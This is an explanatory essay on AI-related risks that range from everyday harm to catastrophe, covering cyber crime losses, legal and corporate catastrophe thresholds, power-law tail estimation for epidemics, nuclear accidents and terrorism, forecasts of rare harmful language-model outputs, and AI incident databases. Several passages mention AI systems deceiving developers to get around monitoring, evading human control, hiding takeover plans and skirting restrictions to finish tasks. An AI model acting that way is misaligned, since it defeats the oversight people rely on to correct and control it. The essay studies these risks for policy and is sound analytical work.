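# Risks that run from present harm to catastrophe, and what they teach about setting priorities

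## What it means for a hazard to run from everyday harm to catastrophe

A continuum risk is a hazard that already does small harms and could do very large ones, where both seem to come from the same mechanism working at different scales. Several dangers that people associate with artificial intelligence may belong in this class, including cyber attacks, help with biological weapons and mass persuasion. The continuity assumption is the premise that small events are informative about large ones. If it holds, officials can learn something about a disaster nobody has yet seen by studying incidents that happen every week. Otherwise, a long record of minor harm may reassure or alarm people for no good reason.

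Cyber crime is the easiest hazard to trace from everyday harm to catastrophe. The everyday harm is a single fraud, in which somebody answers a plausible message and sends money to a thief. The FBI's annual Internet Crime Report (2026) counted 1,008,597 complaints for 2025. *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (Help Net Security, 2026) puts reported losses at $20.877 billion, or about $20,700 per complaint, with 85% of the losses from fraud. The FBI also counted AI-related scams separately for the first time. *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports 22,364 of these complaints, with losses of almost $893 million, or roughly $40,000 each. These figures exclude victims who never came forward.

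The same tricks also work on large organisations. Intruders who breached FIFA, football's governing body, in November 2026 appear to have impersonated an employee, one security executive told Stevenson (2026) in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*. Another said that successful attacks still usually begin with a stolen login or a convincing request for money. Some attacks have physical effects. In October 2026 two French supermarket chains reported an attack that forced refrigerators to shut down. It targeted 150 to 200 Intermarché shops and almost 100 Coopérative U outlets, and Paris prosecutors indicated that it had also caused fires, according to Digital Journal's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (2026).

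A failure of national infrastructure is at the top of the scale. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) draws on a 2018 US federal study of an extreme power cut. Electricity, water, communications, fuel, transport and health care depend on one another, so a hospital that has its power back may still be unable to work if the water and sewage systems are down. No cyber attack has yet caused a failure of that size. Accidents give some idea of what smaller failures cost. *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (CBS News, 2026) put the losses from a run of US technology outages in November 2026 at more than $6 billion. Officials found no evidence that attackers caused the outages, so the figure indicates the cost of such failures but is little evidence of what attackers can do.

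### Bands, cut-offs and early signals

Harms that differ this much are easier to compare by ratio than by difference. A severity band is a range of deaths or financial losses, and its upper limit is usually ten times its lower limit. The average loss per FBI complaint falls in the $10,000 to $100,000 band. Losses from the November outages fall five bands higher, between $1 billion and $10 billion.

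Where catastrophe begins on this scale is a matter of convention, and the conventions in use are far apart.

| Where the cut-off appears | People | Money | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | a single incident |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | more than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or loss | a single incident |
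| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | not stated |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | 100,000 dead | none | one epidemic |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, applies its cut-off only where an advanced ("frontier") model materially contributes to the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the cut-off at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and lawmakers later changed the figure to 50. New York's RAISE Act also started from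 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers then amended it to match California's figures, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

OpenAI uses two cut-offs. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties, follows the figures set in law. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers the dangers the company considers most serious, sets a much higher bar. The company says it did this to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. That bar may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The highest cut-off in the table comes from a study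 in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reach certain capabilities.

The cut-offs of 50 and 100,000 deaths differ by a factor of 2,000, or more than three severity bands. Comparing deaths with money requires an exchange rate. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* treats 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. At that rate, California's $1 billion corresponds to 120 deaths, fairly close to its cut-off of 50. OpenAI's hundreds of billions correspond to at least 24,000 deaths, several times its "thousands", so its money test is much harder to meet than its test in lives. A forecast for one cut-off therefore cannot be used as a forecast for another, even when both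 are called "catastrophic".

California's $1 billion threshold applies to harm from a single incident, so how losses are spread matters as much as their total. Americans reported losing more than twenty times the threshold to internet crime in 2025, but across a million separate incidents. The statute therefore covers decisive catastrophes and leaves out accumulative ones, which build up from many smaller losses.

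Incidents, near misses, and test or trial results that fall below any cut-off are early signals if they bear on the probability of a later catastrophe. SB 53 requires developers to report some of them as "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Laboratory results can also be early signals. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, before any catastrophe had followed from such a capability.

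### Three claims inside "continuum"

Calling a hazard a continuum can mean that the same mechanism produces both the small harm and the catastrophe. It can also mean that medium-sized events come before the catastrophe, so that people see trouble growing, or that the same remedies work at both ends. Each of these claims can be true without the others. An analyst who estimates the chance of a disaster from smaller incidents assumes a shared mechanism and needs medium-sized events to check the estimate. A minister who hopes that spending against fraud will also prevent blackouts assumes shared remedies.

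Four cases show how the claims differ: cyber attack; biological misuse, in which someone uses AI to help cause disease deliberately; hiring software that discriminates against some applicants; and takeover by a misaligned AI, in which a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend takes control away from people.

Everyday and catastrophic cyber attacks share a mechanism for breaking in. The security expert Emerson Brooking told Skinner that a devastating attack would probably start with a weak, unprotected system and use it to reach more important ones. Ordinary intruders proceed in much the same way. But whether a break-in spoils a shop's frozen food or cuts off a region's water depends on what else relies on the system, and we can learn little about that from a count of stolen logins.

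The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also reflect a change in how harm happens. A "High" capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one creates "a qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. For cyberattacks, "High" covers automating and multiplying the kinds of attack that already happen, and "Critical" covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. For biology, "High" covers helping a novice produce a known threat, and "Critical" covers helping an expert develop a new one or completing the whole process without people. Contagion changes how harm happens again, because an infection that passes between people, unlike a poison, can go on spreading long after the attacker has stopped.

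Hiring software can cause everyday harm because a model trained on past decisions can repeat the prejudice in them. If more employers adopt it, more applicants suffer the same injustice, which is serious but does not turn into mass death. In *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, the Trust & Technology Initiative at Cambridge describes a longer route, in which bias combines with technological unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies to lock in far more extreme inequality. Studying biased software alone would therefore reveal only part of the danger.

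The everyday form of takeover is hard to identify. One candidate is deception of the kind that SB 53 makes reportable. Another is the security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as a sign of growing risk. These may be mild forms of takeover, or they may be more ordinary failures, since a model can get around a restriction to finish a task without any lasting aim of gaining power.

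Among these hazards, cyber attack has the strongest record of medium-sized events, including attacks on supermarkets, school platforms and government services. Official US guidance from 2022 lists smaller incidents among the developments to expect before a major one. That record still has no events in the largest size bands.

Far fewer biological events have been recorded, so researchers have asked forecasters to estimate how often events of different severity will occur. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* summarises a 2022 tournament in which specialists in biological risk predicted more uses of bioweapons killing at least 1,000 people than skilled generalist forecasters did, but fewer killing at least 100,000. The two groups thus disagreed about how steeply frequency falls as severity rises, as well as about the overall level of danger.

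Biased hiring can occur at intermediate scales, from one firm to an entire industry, although bands based on deaths or dollars measure it poorly. For loss of control, *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) suggests a middle stage in which people gradually lose control over water and electricity systems that have come to rely on AI. This is a plausible intermediate event for dependence on AI, but less clearly one for AI takeover, because a system capable of planning to seize control would have reason to give no sign of its plan until it expected to succeed.

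The claim that the same remedies work against both everyday harm and catastrophe is the weakest of the three in most of the cases. Better protection of logins should help against both a payment fraud and an intrusion into a power company. Plans for restoring water and electricity in the right order do nothing for the fraud victim, but they may affect how many people die in a long blackout. OpenAI's framework sets different measures at its two thresholds. At "High", the company requires security controls and, for biology and cyber attack, safeguards against misuse before release. At "Critical", it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate protections, and for biology it adds work on pandemic preparedness. Audits can make hiring software fairer, but a locked-in inequality would also need remedies from labour and competition policy. With loss of control, a remedy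 may stop working as the risk becomes more severe. In the highest tier of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company still calls exploratory, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control.

### The near-term and long-term camps

Biased hiring and AI takeover also stood for the two sides of a dispute among researchers on AI and society. In the 2010s, one group concentrated on harms already visible, such as loss of privacy, algorithmic bias and accidents with self-driving cars. Another concentrated on much more advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a human's. People applied the labels "near-term" and "long-term" first to the topics and then to the researchers. Some in the first group called the second group's concerns a distraction from real problems, and some in the second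 replied that the problems they studied were far larger than any others.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide a mistake because the two sets of issues have many connections. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about present work, since research directions, policies and collaborations formed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People worried about the present could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. The connections they stress are between the two bodies of work rather than between the causes of the harms. Their argument therefore gives some support to the idea that the harms share remedies, but leaves open whether biased software and a takeover share a mechanism.

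Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) made a different complaint in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combined several separate questions, and they distinguished four dimensions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its impacts lie, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme they are. Each is a spectrum. Today's systems can have very long-lasting effects, for instance, and Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could become irreversible, a question that fits neither label.

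Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the labels led people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that much of the real disagreement is between people who prefer to work on extreme harms and people who prefer to work on well-understood ones. Their spectrum arranges research topics and does not describe a continuum risk, since two topics can be close together on it without either hazard growing into the other.

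The quarrel had grown louder by 2023, after a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Sætra and Danaher responded with ordinary risk management, placing hazards on a matrix of likelihood and impact. They rated bias as extremely likely but lower in impact, and runaway AI as unlikely but extreme in impact, though they stressed that these placings were only illustrative. An organisation can then tolerate, treat or transfer each risk, or terminate the activity behind it, with effort in proportion to the danger. In their analogy, a chemical company plans for spills and for the eventual end of its business model at the same time.

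They mainly asked people to evaluate a particular risk separately from the politics of risk, which includes who gains when a risk attracts attention. They conceded that some critics would refuse, seeing the supposedly neutral assessment as already political. People may not need to agree on that point to agree on policy. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal concept in which parties agree on measures without agreeing on the reasons for them. Some organisations have since taken positions between the camps. AlgorithmWatch, which works on present harms, explains in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) how it takes long-term risks seriously while rejecting AGI as the sole focus.

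The risk matrix is particularly limited for continuum risks because it gives each hazard only one cell, with one likelihood and one impact. Cyber crime would need a series of cells, from a million losses a year averaging about $20,000 to a national blackout that has never happened. A useful assessment would estimate how quickly the likelihood falls from each cell to the next.

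## Estimating rare disasters from frequent small ones

An exceedance curve shows how quickly likelihood falls as severity rises. For each amount of harm x, it gives the exceedance rate, which is the expected number of events per year that do more harm than x. Insurers and engineers draw the low-severity part of the curve from recorded losses, then extend it to losses larger than any on record. The extension depends on the shape they assume for the curve.

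A common choice for hazards with very large extremes is the power law. Above some minimum harm x_min, the share of events that exceed x is

S(x) = (x/x_min)^(−α)

Multiplying this share by the yearly number of events above x_min gives the exceedance rate. Each step up by one severity band, a factor of ten in harm, divides that rate by 10^α, where α is the tail exponent. The power law expresses the continuity assumption mathematically by keeping this divisor the same everywhere on the curve. If the law holds, an analyst who has counted the events above $1 million and above $10 million also knows the ratio between events above $1 billion and above $10 billion.

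Suppose 100 events a year cause more than $1 million in damage. California's cut-off of $1 billion is 1,000 times higher, so the expected number of events above it is 100 × 1,000^(−α) a year.

| α | Events a year above $1 billion | Average wait | Total harm in each severity band, compared with the band below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 15 months | twice as much |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 years | the same |
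| 1.5 | 0.003 | about 320 years | about a third |

The same everyday record is therefore compatible with a billion-dollar disaster in most years or with one every three centuries.

The last column shows why the average harm per event can be infinite. When α is 1.5, each band adds about a third as much harm as the one below it, so the total is finite. The average event then costs αx_min/(α−1), or $3 million. At an α of 1.1 the average is $11 million, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. When α is 1, every band adds the same amount, and when α is below 1, each band adds more than the one below it. The formula has no highest band, so in both cases the average is infinite.

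No real hazard does infinite harm, because people and property are finite. But where α is 1 or less, the average harm in any past record depends mostly on the largest event and tends to rise as the record gets longer. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) points out that the true mean of such a distribution lies so far out in the tail that observers almost never see it.

### Fitting only the largest events

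Small events make up most of any record and would dominate a curve fitted to all of it, even if large events followed a different pattern. In the peaks-over-threshold method, analysts choose a threshold u, discard everything below it and fit a curve to the rest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, supplies the curve. For a wide class of distributions, the share of events above a high threshold u that also exceed x is close to

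(1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the curve approaches a power law far above the threshold, with α equal to 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the curve falls exponentially, and if ξ is negative, events have a maximum possible size. Dutch engineers have used these methods to decide how high to build dykes, which have to withstand the highest sea level rather than the average.

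Setting the threshold too low lets in events that do not belong to the tail, and setting it too high leaves few events to fit. For a power law, the standard error of α is about α/√k, where k is the number of events above the threshold. With 25 events and an estimate of 1.0, the standard error is 0.2 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. In the example above, the expected number of billion-dollar events across that interval ranges from three every two years to one every 150 years. Even with 100 events, the highest and lowest rates in the interval would differ by a factor of about 15. These ranges also hold only if the tail follows a power law, and so few events are seldom enough to establish that.

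### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the method to 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Three epidemics (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the influenza of 1918) caused nearly three quarters of the deaths.

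The best threshold was about 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so α is about 0.62. Moving ξ by one standard error either way puts α between 0.47 and 0.91. They concede in a footnote that more data might bring the estimate into the range where the mean is finite, though they doubt it.

An epidemic cannot kill more people than there are, so they set a maximum toll of 7.7 billion, the world population in 2020. They then stretched the scale of deaths so that this maximum moved to infinity, fitted the curve on the stretched scale, and converted the result back. This gives a finite average, which they call the shadow mean, of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. Their estimates imply that about one in 90 of these epidemics would kill more than a billion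 people. Varying ξ by up to one standard error in either direction, with β unchanged, gives a range from one in 35 to about one in 500.

Historical death tolls are unreliable, so Cirillo and Taleb tested how much errors in the data affect their estimates. They made 10,000 copies of the data in which each toll varied at random by up to 20%, and another 10,000 that left out between one and seven epidemics. The estimates still indicated an α below 1.

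Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, objected that these tests do not address the main flaw in the data. Most of the list comes from Wikipedia, and it has only one entry between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. Only two of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths are in the first half of the list (up to 1813). Historians have evidently lost track of many smaller epidemics, and deleting more entries at random does not correct for the missing ones.

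Corral also refitted the power law to the 43 epidemics above a threshold of about 33,000 deaths and got an α of 0.34, far below 0.62. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, fitted all 72 epidemics equally well. This distribution has a finite mean, and on a graph with logarithmic axes it bends slowly downwards, while a power law stays straight. Corral generated artificial epidemics from it and could not distinguish them from the real ones on the diagnostic plots that Cirillo and Taleb had relied on.

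The maximum toll made almost no difference to the fit. Even the Black Death moves only from 137.5 million deaths to 138.7 million on the stretched scale. The recorded epidemics therefore provide no evidence about how the curve bends near the maximum, yet the average is finite only because of that bend. Both analyses support the view that a few epidemics cause most of the deaths and that past averages are a poor guide, but neither is precise enough to estimate within a factor of ten how often an epidemic would kill a billion people.

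### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear engineers usually estimate the risk of an accident by analysing the plant rather than the record of past accidents. In probabilistic safety assessment, they list the failures that could start an accident, trace how these could combine, and calculate the probability of each outcome. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compares such predictions with 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009, each of which killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage.

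The recorded losses followed a power law with an α of 0.7 ± 0.1 and no visible upper limit. The curve from safety analysis fell quickly beyond $1 billion, which implied that losses had a finite average and variance. It understated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

The worst nuclear accidents had also been more frequent than safety studies implied. Those studies put the chance of damage to a reactor core at no more than about one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Over the industry's 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operation, that rate implies about one such accident. There had been three to five, depending on how one counts the reactors at Fukushima. The expected number of large radioactive releases was about 0.1, but there had been two to four.

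Sornette and colleagues explain the gap with a simple model of cascading failure. An accident that has reached one level of damage goes on to the next with probability β (unrelated to the scale parameter above), and each further level multiplies the added damage by Λ. If Λ is greater than 1, losses follow a power law with α = |ln β|/ln Λ. The predictions of safety analysis fit a β of 0.90 and a Λ of 1.05, which give an α of about 2.2. The actual losses fit 0.95 and 1.10, which give about 0.5, a little below the direct estimate. Errors of about five percentage points in two inputs can therefore turn a moderate tail into an extreme one. Any calculation that multiplies the probabilities of successive steps is similarly sensitive to small errors if they run in the same direction.

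Sornette and colleagues say the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70% after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, although their averages (3.6 a year before the accident and slightly above two afterwards) imply a fall nearer 40%. The exponent did not change detectably. Operators became better at preventing incidents but apparently no better at stopping an incident from growing. For a hazard of this kind, reducing the rate of small events reduces the rate of catastrophes only by the same proportion.

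Benjamin Sovacool compiled the database by searching newspapers and archives, and it combines several kinds of facility and generations of technology. Sornette and colleagues themselves considered it too unreliable to support policy recommendations. The comparison still shows that a careful engineering model can be wrong mainly about the largest events, where there are the fewest chances to test it.

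### From terrorism and war to extinction

Terrorism has left a much larger record. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 to ask whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical freak. For attacks that killed at least ten people, α was about 1.4. (They give the exponent as 2.4, because they describe the probability of each exact size rather than the share of events above it.)

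They removed the 2001 attack on New York, with 2,749 deaths, and drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining record. They refitted the tail to each sample and calculated the chance that at least one attack of that size would occur in the 40 years. A power law gave 30%, or 35% when they also let the threshold vary. A log-normal tail gave 11%, and a stretched exponential, another curve that eventually falls faster than a power law, gave 19%. The data could not rule out any of these curves, and under all three an attack of that size was unlikely in any one year but not surprising over four decades.

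Their forecast for 2012 to 2021 depended even more on the number of attacks. The chance of at least one attack on the scale of September 11, 2001 was 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with about 2,000, as in 2007, and 64–94% with 10,000. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, judged the middle scenario the most likely but stressed that the uncertainty was wide.

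In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Clauset and Woodard (2014) argued that the smoothness of the curve suggests analysts can estimate large attacks accurately from much less severe ones. Their own study supports this only for short extrapolations. The largest attack left in their data killed about 500 people, so they were extrapolating by a factor of 5.5, less than one severity band. Even over that range, the power-law and log-normal estimates differed by nearly a factor of three.

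Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extrapolated much further. They used an exponent of 0.5 for terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, taken from earlier studies, and calculated the share of attacks that would kill more than five billion people as (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 0.000014. They assumed that there would be one attack a year and that 10% of attacks on that scale would end in extinction, which gave an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

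For war they used an exponent of 0.41, which implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill at least five billion people. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons are responsible for 10% of the most extreme cases, and that 10% of those lead to extinction. This gave an extinction risk of five in ten million a year.

These calculations run from one death to five billion, a span of nearly ten severity bands. The terrorism estimate already fails at the bottom of that range. One attack a year with an exponent of 0.5 implies about 13 attacks with ten or more deaths over 42 years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their rate from a review that lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, but only one of these, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone, and it caused five deaths. Many of the others were hoaxes, threats or attacks without casualties. Counting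 only deadly attacks would cut the estimate by a factor of about 40. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also illustrate the exponent with an attack by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo that caused more than 1,000 casualties, mostly injuries, but then apply the exponent to deaths.

The result is also extremely sensitive to α. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the estimate nine times smaller. Raising it to 1.4, the figure for terrorism of all kinds, makes the estimate several hundred million times smaller. An analyst would need a very strong reason to prefer one value of α over another, and a handful of deadly attacks with unconventional weapons is too little data to provide one.

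Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the method "naive power law extrapolation" and warn that their figures could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They compare it with two other approaches, an informal survey of conference participants and a calculation based on laboratory accidents. The highest figure from the three approaches is more than 10,000 times the lowest. They also argue that great uncertainty about a very small probability should not reassure us, because the true risk may be higher than the estimate. This is a reasonable argument for studying the danger, but it depends little on the power law.

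Estimates of extinction risk from natural hazards can be checked against how long humans have survived. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) argues that our species would be unlikely to have lasted 200,000 years if the annual risk of natural extinction were high. It concludes that this risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. An extrapolation from past epidemics that gave an annual extinction risk above one in 14,000 would therefore almost certainly be wrong. Estimates for engineered weapons can't be checked this way, because humans have lived with them for only about a century.

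### Rare behaviour in language models

Extrapolation is easier to test when researchers can also produce the large sample. A company may test a language model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions, so behaviour too rare to appear in testing may still appear in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for a way to predict such behaviour.

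A model's answers to the same query vary, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer even if the model almost always refuses. Jones and colleagues measured this probability for every query in a small test and converted it to a logarithmic score. They plotted the ten highest scores against how rare each was, drew a straight line through them, and extended the line to larger numbers of queries. Like peaks over threshold, the method leaves out the ordinary cases.

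In one set of trials, the researchers used 900 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be. They measured danger as the probability that a query would draw out information about harmful chemical or biological substances. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across all the sample sizes they tried. A line fitted to only the extreme scores underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores. The researchers could therefore test directly which curve worked better, which the data on epidemics and terrorism did not allow, and found that it was the one fitted to the extremes.

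Their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, well short of the billions a popular model receives. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. The forecasts estimate how often a model misbehaves, not how much harm follows. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries may cause no injury or may contribute to a disaster.

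*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user messages marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. One forecast, based on 250 messages, was too low by a factor of about 60.

They trace such failures mainly to the shape of the tail. If one message in a hundred million belongs to an unusually dangerous kind, a test of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion messages in use will contain about 100. The line then describes only the familiar kinds of message. Random noise tends to make the forecast too high, so a model's record of cautious forecasts would not reveal the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum retrained the models until their worst failures lay close to the line, a remedy that is not available for epidemics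 or terrorism. Retraining reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

### What AI incident databases can supply

To apply tail methods to real-world harm from AI, analysts would need a record that gives the size of each event in deaths or money, uses a consistent rule for what counts as one event, and is nearly complete above some threshold. Cyber crime comes closest to meeting these conditions, because police and insurers have long recorded losses in money. General databases of AI incidents meet none of them well.

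The number of recorded AI incidents is the smallest obstacle to estimating rare disasters from them. The AI Incident Database, which collects mainly press reports, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which reclassifies the database's entries, held 1,498 in June 2026. Cirillo and Taleb had only 25 events above their threshold. But the AI entries cover many unrelated mechanisms, so a single tail fitted to all of them would not describe any particular hazard. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that 567 of the tracker's incidents involve malicious actors, 243 discrimination or toxic content, and 196 misinformation.

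The tracker rates the severity of each incident on ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. These ratings only rank a severe harm above a moderate one. They don't show whether it is three times worse or 3,000 times worse, so there is no x to enter in the formula. Giudici and colleagues add that information on severity is often missing or inconsistent.

The share of incidents that raters consider minor is no substitute, because journalists leave out most minor incidents, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose α is 1, with 100 events a year above $1 million and ten above $10 million. If the press covers all ten large events but only a fifth of the other 90, the record will contain 28 events above $1 million and ten above $10 million. These counts imply an α of about 0.45 and about 1.3 events a year above $1 billion, which is 13 times the true rate. Raising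 the threshold to $10 million would remove the error, but it would also discard nearly two thirds of an already short record.

Databases also define incidents differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the definitions used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the EU's AI Act require harm to have occurred. There is also no agreement on whether a failure that recurs, or that affects thousands of people through one model, counts as one incident or many.

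Counting database entries can give a very different result from counting conversations. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in US users. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. The estimate is so high because a few entries summarised reports about large groups of users.

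Records can also reflect how investigators find events more than how often the events occur. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 cases involving AI agents, systems that act through software tools, and found actual harm in 38% of them. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 cases that were attacks seen in real use or failures without an attacker, but in only five of the 285 cases that were vulnerabilities researchers had disclosed or demonstrated. If researchers published more demonstrations, the overall percentage would fall even if agents became no safer.

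Voluntary reports are also hard to interpret because their number depends on how much people use a system, how often that use causes harm, and how likely somebody is to report the harm. A doubling of reports could come from a change in any of these. Severe events are more likely to attract attention, so the record gives the wrong α as well as the wrong overall rate. If every event had the same chance of being reported, only the overall rate would be wrong. Kumar and colleagues point to aviation, where NASA has long collected voluntary safety reports and states that they cannot show the total frequency of problems or a stable trend. Mengesha and colleagues accordingly treat the harm recorded in public databases as a lower bound on the true amount.

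California keeps a better record for self-driving cars. It requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and it also collects data on miles driven, so analysts can calculate collisions per mile. Abraham and colleagues compared these filings with 75 incidents between 2014 and 2025 from the AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports. In the database, 57% of months had no incidents, and reports arrived an average of 170 days late. They concluded that statistical models of such data were inadequate by themselves and that panels of experts should interpret them.

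The reporting laws for advanced AI will fill little of this gap. They mostly leave out the small and medium-sized events that a tail estimate starts from. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the California and New York laws apply to a handful of developers, cover only the gravest events, and do not require reports to be published. The EU's AI Act reaches more companies, but their reports go to different authorities that have no mandate to combine or publish them. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for recording AI near misses, which other high-risk industries collect routinely.

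## Turning capability tests into estimates of expected harm

No AI-assisted epidemic has yet occurred, so analysts have no record of losses to which they could fit a curve. A risk model offers another way to estimate the danger. Analysts split a route to harm into steps, estimate each one and combine the estimates, much as nuclear engineers do in probabilistic safety assessment. In its simplest form,

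expected harm a year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 1,000 criminal groups each attempt ten intrusions a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is then $50 million a year. If AI raised each of the four numbers by half, the expected loss would be about five times as large. Tests of AI systems usually provide evidence about only one or two of these numbers. The others must come from crime statistics, historical analogies or expert judgement.

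Nobody knows the numbers exactly, so modellers give each one a range. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values and records the result. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a distribution of results. Modellers usually report its median (the middle value) and a 90% range, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

### A lone attacker with a virus

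Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, used this method in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The model covers one narrow route to harm, in which one person or a group of up to five makes and releases a known virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Only attacks that cause an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people within three years count. Righetti chose these attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to raise their chances.

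The table gives the central estimates for three groups of people. Arrows mark the inputs that change in a scenario with much more capable AI.

| Input | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
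| Share of those who would also succeed outside it | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

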